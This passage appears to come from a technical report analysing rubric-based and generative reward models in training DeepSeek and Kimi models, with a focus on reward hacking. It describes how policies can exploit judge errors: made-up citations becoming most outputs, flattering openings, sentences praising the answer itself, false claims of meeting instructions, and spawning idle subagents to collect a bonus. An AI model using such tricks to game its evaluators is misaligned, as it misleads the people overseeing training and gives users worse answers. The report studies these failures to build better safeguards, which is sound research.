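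Suppose the label prefers response B. Scores of 6 for A and 7 for B earn +1, and so do scores of 1 and 10. Scores of 7 and 7 earn −1. The reward therefore depends only on whether the best response gets the highest score, not on how far apart the scores are or how any other responses are ordered. This could matter if the judge's scores were later used to train a policy, because GRPO's advantages depend on the spacing of scores across a group.

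Both stages lasted 900 steps. The reinforcement learning stage used a batch size of 512 and 237,000 labelled examples. That is a little under two passes over the data if the batch size counts examples, or about half a pass if it counts judgements, since the judge wrote four per example. This stage took 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

The researchers tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and found 0.08 the most stable, which is twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on certain parts of the benchmarks, including ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards some other domains. The KL penalty also had to preserve the output format, because this stage had no separate format reward.

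So even the judge needed a strong constraint to keep it close to its starting model, although its reward came from a simple comparison with stored labels. This is only indirect evidence about rubric training, because no rubric judge supplied the reward. It does show that a reward can be hard to dispute on each example and still damage a model when that constraint is weak.

### Voting over several judgements

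Liu and colleagues sample the trained judge up to 32 times on the same responses, shuffle the order of the responses each time, and add up the scores. A second network, the meta reward model, can first filter out poor judgements. It outputs a single number and was trained to predict whether a judgement had picked the labelled winner. By default, the filter keeps the higher-rated half of the judgements.

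One of the paper's examples compares two short programs for computing a number sequence. One program adds an extra term by mistake, and the other is correct. Three judgements gave these scores:

| Judgement | Faulty program | Correct program | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

The first judgement reported an error in both programs and produced a tie. The other two found the real error, and the correct program won the vote 27 to 20. The meta reward model rated the first judgement far below the others. Leaving it out changes the totals to 19 and 12, but the gap stays at 7 because a tie adds equally to both sides.

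Summing also gives a finer scale. A single judgement ranges from 1 to 10, while the sum of 32 judgements ranges from 32 to 320. This makes ties rarer, which would help in policy training because GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a group have the same score.

### Results on preference benchmarks

The main comparison uses four sets of labelled preferences. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. PPE Preference comes from crowdsourced human choices, and PPE Correctness pairs right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-BTRM is a conventional learned reward model that the researchers trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data.

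| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM (learned scalar model) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Generative pairwise judge, same training | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
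| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

(One of the paper's tables gives 69.0 for RMB with 32 votes, but the average fits the 69.7 in the appendix.)

The single judgement in this table was generated by always choosing the most probable next token. Voting needs random sampling, and one randomly sampled judgement averages only 67.9. Eight votes raise this to 70.6 and 32 votes to 71.0, so most of the benefit of plain voting comes from the first eight. Adding the filter raises the score to 72.0 with eight judgements and 72.8 with 32.

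On RewardBench, a vote over 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a single judgement from the 671-billion-parameter version, which scored 88.4. But the larger model was fine-tuned on only 50,000 examples and had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The averages also hide DeepSeek-GRM's weakness at judging correctness. On PPE Correctness, where guessing would score 50 percent, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 percent and the conventional reward model 66.7 percent. On the programming questions in that set, DeepSeek-GRM scored only 50.1 percent. When the researchers gave it the correct answer to each question, its score on the whole set rose to 91.6 percent. Including the correct answer in a rubric may therefore improve a judge's accuracy more than training the judge to write better criteria.

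### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

In all these tests, DeepSeek-GRM grades existing responses from models that weren't trained to score well with it. But a policy in training keeps producing new responses, and each update makes the ones that the judge overrates more common. Responses that benefit from a judging mistake too rare to affect a benchmark can eventually make up most of the policy's output.

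Suppose 1 response in 1,000 contains a made-up citation, and the judge scores such responses 3 points too high on a 10-point scale. The judge makes no other errors, and all the other responses deserve the same score. In a benchmark of random pairs, about 1 pair in 500 would include a made-up citation, so the judge could get every one of those pairs wrong and still be 99.8 percent accurate.

Now suppose a policy trains against the same judge, and training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy for that objective gives each response a probability proportional to

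(starting probability) × exp(score / β)

Compared with an ordinary response, one with a made-up citation becomes more likely by a factor of exp(3/β).

| β | Growth in the odds | Share of responses with a made-up citation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 20 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 403 times | 29% |
| 0.3 | about 22,000 times | 96% |

(These values of β apply to raw scores out of 10, so they are not comparable with the coefficients of 0.04 or 0.08 above.)

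The judge's benchmark accuracy is the same in every row. A short run could hide the problem as effectively as a strong penalty does, because it would stop long before the policy reaches the limit the formula describes.

Voting would not correct an error that the judge repeats on every attempt. If the judge always scores made-up citations higher, adding up 32 votes multiplies the unfair gap by 32, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The meta reward model might catch some consistent errors, but it is itself a learned network with a single output, and policies have exploited models of that kind before.

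Benchmark accuracy still matters, because a policy can't learn anything useful from a judge that does no better than chance. Better judges may also be harder to exploit, as the larger reward models were in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a benchmark score doesn't measure how far training can move a policy before the judge's scores become misleading.

Faulty labels also make a benchmark less reliable. Liu and colleagues list one case as a failure of their judge, in which a user complained that a table of cryptocurrency prices was wrong. One response admitted that it had no live data and explained where to find the prices. The other gave new figures and presented them as current. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first response 7 and the second 5, but the label favored the second. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the judge's inability to check live prices, and its critique did praise the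 second response for accuracy it couldn't confirm. But if the second model had no live data either, the label favors made-up prices, and a judge trained to agree with such labels would learn to favor them too.

### No policy trained against DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against their judge. They list its use in online reinforcement learning as future work and note that generating critiques is much slower than running a conventional reward model, which limits large-scale use. Sampling around eight judgements in parallel would keep the delay modest but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

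The paper describes the judge as more robust than the conventional model and suggests that the conventional model can be hacked. It supports this with the neuroscience example, in which DeepSeek-BTRM preferred the response labelled worse and DeepSeek-GRM did not. That example is one fixed pair of responses, neither of which came from a policy trained on either model's scores. The paper used reinforcement learning only to train judges, so it has no evidence on how long a policy could train with this reward.

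### DeepSeek-R1 and the last 400 steps

DeepSeek's reports on its chat models contain better evidence about training length. In late 2024 the company was already using a general-purpose model as a judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using V3's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. V3 scored 89.6 on RewardBench with six votes and 87.0 with one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning models that also appeared in *Nature*, describes two very different uses of reward. The first model, R1-Zero, learned only from code that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

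R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over its questions, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. Its average accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The KL penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting point, because the coefficient was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

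R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, and even this reward penalized neither fault. DeepSeek later tested a remedy on a smaller model, adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without that reward, whereas adding it kept consistency stable but slightly reduced coding performance. A quality missing from a rubric could decline in the same gradual way, and a short run might not reveal the decline.

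The main R1 model also needed to handle writing and general conversation, where code can't check the answer. For these prompts DeepSeek trained two conventional reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 compared the responses in each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

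The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking". At 32 questions per step, those 400 steps could have included at most 12,800 general prompts. R1-Zero had trained on code-checked rewards for 26 times as many steps as the final stage spent on preference rewards.

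The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives evidence of this limit. When DeepSeek trained with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. Carefully balancing lengths did not prevent this. The pattern resembles the curves Gao and colleagues measured, although programming skill is an indirect measure of helpfulness. The policy may have exploited the reward model's errors, or it may have lost some programming ability while learning a different style of answer. If people or another judge had rated its general answers throughout the run, their ratings would have distinguished between these explanations.

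Stopping at 400 steps seems to have worked. The table compares the model before and after the whole final stage.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult requests, GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| CodeForces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

General answers improved a great deal, and programming improved too. GPT-4 Turbo was an outside judge, since it supplied no reward, but its grading was not fully independent of the training. DeepSeek-V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format to compare responses for the helpfulness model, so the policy was trained to satisfy a grading procedure similar to the one in the test. The table also combines the effects of 1,300 steps of other training and 400 steps with preference rewards, so we can't tell from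 it how much each contributed.

Few of the other anchors would have slowed the policy's drift much. Most settings carried over from the first stage of R1's training, which again used a KL coefficient of 0.001. That stage's clipping limit was 10, which let a token's probability rise to eleven times its earlier value before clipping applied, compared with 1.2 times under the usual limit of 0.2. The policy also continued to train on reasoning problems with rewards checked by code, which probably protected its programming and math skills. The short schedule seems to have been the main safeguard for general answers.

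R1's preference rewards came from conventional models with a single output, so none of this tests a rubric. But *DeepSeek-R1* warns more broadly that any reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and it names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and only "hundreds of steps" of reinforcement learning, and hoped that someone would later develop a robust reward model.

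### Rubrics in DeepSeek-V4

By 2026 DeepSeek described its reward model as robust. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using conventional reward models in the V4 series. For tasks that code can't easily check, DeepSeek prepared training data guided by rubrics and used a generative reward model to grade the policy's responses.

DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge, jointly training one network with reinforcement learning to write responses and to grade them. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes "highly robust scoring" to the judge's ability to draw on the policy's reasoning, and says the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

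Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mostly to policies producing responses that a fixed reward model had never learned to grade. A judge that trains alongside the policy could learn to grade these responses, provided that its labelled examples include recent ones. But because the same network is both policy and judge, if it has learned something false, it may write the error as the policy and then accept it as the judge. The human annotations are the main check on such errors, and a small set can't cover every kind of response that a policy might learn to produce.

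Two other parts of the process could limit the damage. DeepSeek applied length penalties during reinforcement learning, with a different setting for each of the model's three reasoning modes, which should discourage padding. It also trained separate specialist models for different subjects and then combined more than ten of them into one. For this last step, called on-policy distillation, the final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. It minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists:

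loss = w₁ KL(final model ‖ specialist 1) + … + w_N KL(final model ‖ specialist N)

The formula contains no rubric score, so the final model can't exploit the judge directly during this step, but it can still copy any tricks a specialist has already learned. Because the specialists are trained separately, developers can stop each run at a different point, and a problem in one subject need not harm training in the others.

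*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4's training largely follows that of its predecessor, V3.2, except that distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Its account of this process includes no step count for the rubric-guided training, no curve of quality over time, and no experiment in which a specialist trained for longer and an outside judge measured the result. The claim of robustness therefore rests on the argument for the design.

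The results that Liu and colleagues published also don't automatically apply to V4's judge. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the abbreviation GRM but doesn't name DeepSeek-GRM as the model, and the two designs differ. DeepSeek-GRM was a separate judge with 27 billion parameters, and its weights stayed fixed after its own training ended. V4's judge keeps changing with the policy, so a benchmark score that is accurate at the start of a run might not be accurate at the end.

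Such gaps are common in reports on commercial models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists V4 and Kimi K2 among several production systems trained with rubric-like criteria, and notes that their developers often document these practices only in part.

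## Kimi K2's self-critique rubric reward

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has published more detail about its rubric reward than DeepSeek has about V4's. Its July 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Moonshot trained K2 with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. It used verifiable rewards for mathematics, programming and other checkable tasks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 ranked its own answers, and Moonshot calls the reward based on this ranking the self-critique rubric reward.

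### How K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot calls K2 the actor when it writes answers and the critic when it judges them during training. K2 learned to judge before reinforcement learning began, from a mix of public and in-house preference data included in its supervised fine-tuning.

In each round of training, the actor writes several answers to a prompt. The critic compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking determines the reward used to update the actor. Meanwhile, the actor attempts tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot uses those attempts to keep updating the critic.

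The critic is free to weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", presumably the preferences it has already learned, although Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory. It doesn't add up weighted verdicts, as the formula from Gunjal and colleagues does, so a list of the criteria each answer met would not be enough to reconstruct the ranking.

*Kimi K2* doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a number. One simple way is to use the share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose someone asks whether to learn the piano or the guitar first, and K2 writes four answers:

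| Answer | Comparisons won | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the guitar, with reasons | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Compares the two and concludes that it depends | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Praises the question, then recommends the guitar | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Recommends the guitar, then explains why this is a helpful answer | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

With this rule, the mean reward in every group is 0.5 however good or bad the answers are, so a plot of average reward over training would be flat. To see progress or decline, Moonshot would have to compare the answers with something fixed, such as answers from the original model.

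Ranking also keeps rewarding a trick that fools the critic. Suppose answers with the trick beat all answers without it, and two answers of the same kind split the win. In a group of four, the answers with the trick then score two-thirds of a point more than the others, whether one answer uses it or three do. The advantage disappears only when all four answers use it.

### The rubrics

Moonshot published three core rubrics, which express the values it wants in an assistant:

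- *Clarity and relevance* favours short answers that fully address the request. When the user asks for a choice, the answer should give one definite recommendation.
- *Conversational fluency and engagement* favours natural dialogue, useful observations, a fitting tone and sparing use of follow-up questions.
- *Objective and grounded interaction* penalizes flattery and remarks about the query itself, such as how odd it is.

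None of the three mentions whether an answer is correct. Moonshot lists factuality among the aims of the self-critique reward, so for open-ended prompts factuality must depend on the critic's own preferences or on the rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot didn't publish any of those rubrics.

The published list also has two prescriptive rubrics, which Moonshot wrote to stop reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The other forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. Such a sentence adds nothing for the user, but it could persuade a judge to overrate the answer.

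Narrow rules like these are easy for a judge to apply but also easy for a policy to evade. For example, an answer with a compliment in its last sentence doesn't break the rule about openings. The core rubric against flattery would still cover it, but the critic would have to decide what counts as excessive praise, and a policy can exploit that kind of judgment more easily.

For prompts with complicated instructions, Moonshot used code to check measurable requirements, such as length, and a language model to judge the rest. It added a separate "hack-check layer" to detect answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. An example would be a 300-word answer that begins "Here is a summary in under 100 words." Moonshot presents such false claims as a potential problem, and doesn't report how often K2 made them or how many the check caught.

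### Training the critic on checkable tasks

Like V4's judge, K2's critic keeps learning while the policy trains. Moonshot updates it using the current policy's attempts with known results. Moonshot argues that this grounds the critic's subjective judgments in objective data, and that progress on checkable tasks improves its judgments on tasks without a check.

As with V4, the updates should also keep the policy's latest output from becoming unfamiliar to the critic.

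Checkable tasks provide evidence only about correctness. If K2 writes a right and a wrong solution to an equation and the critic prefers the wrong one, an update can correct the critic, but the equation's answer doesn't show which of two short stories is better. One judge can be better than another at assessing correctness and worse at assessing other qualities. In DeepSeek's benchmarks, the conventional reward model beat DeepSeek-GRM on correctness but lost to it on helpfulness and harmlessness.

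The critic could therefore become better at mathematics while its judgments of writing stay the same or get worse. Even if the skill transfers, it may apply only to the parts of an open-ended answer that resemble a checkable problem, such as a calculation in financial advice.

Moonshot's collection of "verifiable" tasks also includes some without exact checks. A language model judges whether responses follow certain instructions, and a model grades safety tests with a rubric. For a faithfulness task, Moonshot trained another judge to find sentences with factual claims that the supplied text doesn't support. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify which of these tasks provide data for the critic. If they all do, the critic may learn some of the other judges' mistakes.

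The paper also doesn't specify the critic's training loss, how often the critic is updated, or whether the actor and critic share one set of weights throughout. If they do, training the actor could also change the critic's preferences, even without a deliberate update to the critic.

### The training objective

For each prompt x, the previous version of the policy, written π_old, produces K responses y₁ to y_K. Training then adjusts the current policy π to minimize

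loss = the average over the K responses of [r(x, yᵢ) − r̄(x) − τ log(π(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x))]²

Here r(x, yᵢ) is the reward for response i, and r̄(x) is the mean reward of the K responses. The logarithm measures how much more or less likely the whole response has become since π_old generated it. The positive constant τ controls the size of the change.

The squared term is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ, which sets a target for how much each response's probability should change. With τ = 0.5 and the rewards in the piano example, the top answer should become 2.7 times as likely, the middle two 1.4 and 0.72 times as likely, and the bottom one 0.37 times as likely. With τ = 1, the top and bottom targets are closer to no change, at about 1.6 and 0.61.

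K2's objective leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it doesn't amplify the critic's small mistakes in the same way. But if the reward comes from a ranking, this benefit mostly disappears for open-ended tasks, because a ranking spreads the rewards for four nearly identical answers as far apart as those for four very different ones.

The τ term works like a KL penalty, but it measures the change from π_old rather than from the model that began reinforcement learning. At each iteration, Moonshot's system generates new responses with the latest weights, which become the new π_old. K2's reference therefore moves at every iteration, whereas DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps. As a result, the penalty limits each update but not the total drift.

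A simplified calculation shows how the updates add up. If the reward were a fixed score and every iteration fully reached its target, the probability of a response after n iterations would be proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(n × score / τ)

A single run with a penalty of τ/n for moving away from the original model would give the same result, so the effective penalty shrinks as training continues. The table applies this to the earlier example of a judge that scores made-up citations 3 points too high, with τ set to 10 and 0.1 percent of responses containing a made-up citation at the start.

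| Iterations | Equivalent penalty towards the original model | Share with a made-up citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.33 | 89% |

Each update in this table raises the odds of a made-up citation by only 35 percent. The real pace could be very different, because K2's updates wouldn't fully reach their targets and its critic changes over time. But the τ term alone would not stop this kind of drift.

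### Other anchors

Joint training on checkable tasks is probably K2's strongest protection against a general decline. If pursuing higher scores from the critic made the policy worse at reasoning or programming, the policy would lose reward on those tasks. Joint training does little to protect qualities that matter only in open-ended answers, such as the originality of a story.

Moonshot also added the PTX loss, which raises the probability of hand-selected, high-quality samples during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep the policy from forgetting those samples or overfitting to the training tasks. Unlike the τ term, the PTX loss pulls the policy towards a fixed target. Moonshot says the loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of subjects, but doesn't give the size of the dataset or the weight of the loss.

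K2's training system sets a token budget for each type of task, cuts off responses that exceed it, and penalizes them. This limits one of the most common ways to exploit a judge, writing longer answers, though a policy can still pad its answers up to the budget.

The last of these measures is temperature decay, which makes sampling less random as training proceeds. On tasks like creative writing, Moonshot starts with a high temperature so that K2 tries varied responses, then lowers it. Late in the run, the policy produces fewer unusual responses, so it is less likely to find a new way to exploit the reward. Temperature decay doesn't limit how far the weights can move, though. It also makes stability harder to measure. Answers sampled at a lower temperature vary less, so quality could appear to stabilize because of the schedule, even if the reward is flawed.

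### Evidence for "robust and scalable alignment"

Moonshot claims that grounding the critic in verifiable data "enables robust and scalable alignment" with goals that can't be checked. To test that claim, we would need to know how long the run was and how quality changed during it.

*Kimi K2* plots the loss at every step of pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learned from 15.5 trillion tokens of text. The plot is unsmoothed and shows no sudden spikes. For reinforcement learning, the report gives no number of steps, no values for K or τ, and no curve of reward or quality. It therefore documents stability only for pre-training, which involved no judge.

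The Kimi K2 report also has no experiment that isolates the self-critique reward. The simplest would be to train a second policy with the same data and anchors but without that reward. Moonshot credits its approach with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much the self-critique reward contributed.

Another useful experiment would be to freeze the critic at its starting weights and compare the resulting policy with one trained using the updated critic. If an outside judge found that quality eventually fell with the frozen critic but held up with the updated one, that would strongly support Moonshot's explanation. If both policies declined at the same point, training the critic on checkable tasks would not have solved the problem. If neither declined, the run might have been too short or the other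 anchors too strong to tell. Moonshot reports no such comparison, so its claim of robustness depends on the reasoning behind the design and the quality of the finished model.

### Results for the finished model

Arena-Hard v2.0 uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. The figures are win rates in percent for models that answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
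|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 59.8 |

An appendix describes both of K2's results as state of the art, but Claude Opus 4 did better on hard prompts. K2's creative writing result is much more impressive, at 12 points ahead of the next model. Moonshot designed the self-critique reward for creative writing, among other tasks, so this lead is the best sign that the reward was useful. Supervised fine-tuning, the curated samples and the higher early temperature could also have contributed. A model judge may also favor some of the same qualities as the critic, which would make its judgments less independent than they seem.

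Moonshot ran a second comparison on its own set of Chinese user queries and restricted access to the data to prevent overfitting. K2 won 65.4 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, 64.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3, and lost about 17 percent against each model. Moonshot doesn't say in the report whether people or a model decided the winners.

The most independent evidence comes from LMSYS Arena, a public website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models, based on more than 3,000 votes. The voters didn't use Moonshot's rubrics, so a model that had learned only to satisfy the critic should have ranked poorly.

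All these results describe one finished model. They don't include the model from before reinforcement learning or any checkpoint during it.

### Overconfident answers

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rubrics' prescriptive rules penalize disclaimers and phrases like "I might be wrong", and their preference for clarity rewards a single decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation. As a result, the model may occasionally overstate its certainty, according to *Kimi K2*.

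The piano example shows how this could happen. "It depends on the person" may be the most accurate of the four answers, but it loses to a firm recommendation because the rubric requires one definite choice. The problem is in the rubric, since the critic applied it correctly.

Neither of the two prescriptive rules Moonshot published mentions disclaimers or hedging. Either K2's critic used other rules that Moonshot didn't publish, or it applied the ban on self-justification to any comment in an answer about the answer itself, even a modest one. In the second case, a rule Moonshot wrote to stop one form of reward hacking would have created a new bias.

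Longer training would probably strengthen this tendency, since the critic would keep preferring confident answers to hedged ones. Updating the critic on checkable tasks may not help much, because those tasks have definite answers and give it little practice at recognizing when uncertainty is the right response.

The results above wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. A voter who doesn't know the answer to a question may well prefer the more confident response. K2 correctly answered 31 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but *Kimi K2* doesn't report how many of the others the model declined to answer and how many it got wrong, which would measure overconfidence directly.

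### Does a successful release show that the reward held up?

One could argue that K2 shows long training against a self-critique reward can work without serious exploitation of the critic. Moonshot used this reward on a very large model and released the weights, and K2 did well in thousands of blind comparisons. On this argument, if the policy had seriously exploited its critic, people would have noticed flattery, padding or empty answers, and K2 would not have ranked so high.

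This argument does rule out severe and obvious damage from the reward before the released checkpoint, unless the rest of the training repaired it. It also rests on more realistic evidence than a small experiment, because real users asked K2 about all kinds of subjects.

However, developers choose which checkpoint to release. If they see quality start to fall, they can stop the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint, so the public sees a model from near the peak. *Kimi K2* doesn't describe how Moonshot chose its final checkpoint, but we would expect a good release whether or not the reward would have failed with more training.

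The release is only weak evidence that the reward would hold up over a long run, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we initially give the reward a 50 percent chance of holding up. Suppose also that the chance of a good release is 90 percent if the reward would hold up and 80 percent if it would eventually fail, since the developers can stop training before it does. Seeing a good release then raises the probability that the reward would hold up from 50 to only 53 percent.

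K2's other rewards weaken the inference further. Its skill at mathematics and programming came largely from training with exact checks. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot also had a model grade simulated tool-use sessions against rubrics, and kept only the successful ones for supervised fine-tuning. A filter like this is safer than a reward because the policy doesn't keep adapting to the grader. The finished model shows that the combination worked, but the self-critique reward may have contributed only a small part of its success.

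### Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot extended the approach to more tasks in its next major release. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes generative reward models that grade chat answers as well as the work of coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. These models score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot still uses them alongside verified rewards, which tie the policy to checkable results.

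K2.5's main change to the rubrics is the use of several alternative sets for different kinds of task. Moonshot introduced them to reduce reward hacking and to avoid overfitting to a single set of preferences. A trick that satisfies one set may fail under another, but one that exploits a general weakness in the judge could still work under all of them. The method section of *Kimi K2.5* has no experiment comparing one set of rubrics with several. It mentions that the reward model also learns from text and image tasks together, but doesn't say whether Moonshot still updates it on checkable tasks during the run, as with K2.

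K2.5 also uses a new training objective that works on individual tokens instead of whole responses. If a token's probability has moved too far in either direction from its value under the previous policy, π_old, the objective drops the reward signal for that token. PPO's clipping only blocks further movement in the rewarded direction. Moonshot found the stricter rule essential for stability on long tasks with many tool calls, and also kept a penalty on each token's change in probability. Both limits are measured against π_old, so neither prevents gradual drift from the original model.

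Moonshot found that one of its earlier constraints, a rigid token budget, trained models to cut their reasoning short, and they couldn't make good use of more tokens when they had them. It now alternates between periods with and without a budget, and applies the budget only to problems the model already solves often enough. In a test on K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, this method shortened outputs by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance.

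*Kimi K2.5* includes training curves in which accuracy on four visual benchmarks keeps rising as Moonshot uses more computation for reinforcement learning, and it describes these runs as long. But the rewards came from task outcomes, such as whether the model had correctly counted the objects in an image. The curves are evidence that training with checkable rewards can continue for a long time, which R1-Zero had already suggested. The method section has no similar curve or step count for the rubric reward.

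The clearest example of reward hacking in that section also involves a different reward, a small bonus Moonshot gave K2.5 for dividing a job among several copies of itself. A policy could collect this bonus by starting many copies with no useful work to do. To discourage this, Moonshot added a reward for completed subtasks, and it gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero so that only the result of the whole job counted by the end. Phasing out a reward limits how long a policy can exploit it. Moonshot doesn't describe doing the same with the rubric reward, and open-ended tasks would have no exact check to replace it.

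The abstract of *Kimi K3* (Kimi Team, 2026), the July report on Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, highlights reinforcement learning across "general, agentic, and coding domains". The general tasks may still use a rubric reward, but the abstract doesn't describe how Moonshot scored them or how long it trained on them.

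## The Rubrics as Rewards study in medicine and science

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all combined their model-graded rewards with other rewards, which makes it hard to say what the rubrics contributed. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI study by Gunjal and colleagues, is easier to interpret. The researchers trained a small open model on public data, and the rubric is the only reward they describe. They released a first version in July 2025 and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

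### From reference answers to rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues assembled 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 science questions, each with a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. They used GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science to write a separate rubric for each question, based on the question and its reference answer.

The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria in four categories:

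- Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover helpful style and extra depth.
- Pitfall criteria cover mistakes or omissions that are common on that particular question.

The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so the models mostly stayed near the minimum.

Many of the questions resemble exam questions. One sample criterion in the instructions is whether a response identifies option (B) as correct, and *ClinAlign* (2026), a later study in which physicians revised the rubrics, describes the medical set as mainly exam-style. A judge can check whether a response identifies the correct option more reliably than whether advice suits a worried patient, so the training reward was probably more accurate than a rubric reward for open-ended advice would be.

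### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The researchers turned verdicts into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted average described at the start of this report. In implicit aggregation, the judge received the whole rubric with its category labels and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

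One of the paper's sample rubrics is for a question about bicarbonate, which helps keep blood from becoming too acidic. The example below is on the same subject, but its question, criteria and verdicts are invented. What is the bicarbonate concentration in a patient's arterial blood if the pH is 7.40 and the carbon dioxide pressure is 40 mmHg? The answer is about 24 mmol/L.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
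|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: gives a value of about 24 mmol/L | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Important: uses the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Important: says that the level is normal | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Optional: gives the normal range | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Pitfall: mentions converting carbon dioxide pressure to a concentration | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

The weights sum to 3.6. Response A scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.6 = 0.92, and response B, which skips the conversion, scores 2.4 / 3.6 = 0.67.

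This calculation depends on the pitfall being phrased positively, as Gunjal and colleagues say theirs were. However, they instructed the rubric writer to begin every pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give it a negative weight. The pitfall in their own bicarbonate sample is also phrased negatively. If the pitfall above read "Does not mention converting carbon dioxide pressure to a concentration", a judge reading it literally would mark it as met for response B and not met for response A. With a weight of +0.9, the two scores would swap, and training would favour the response that omits the conversion.

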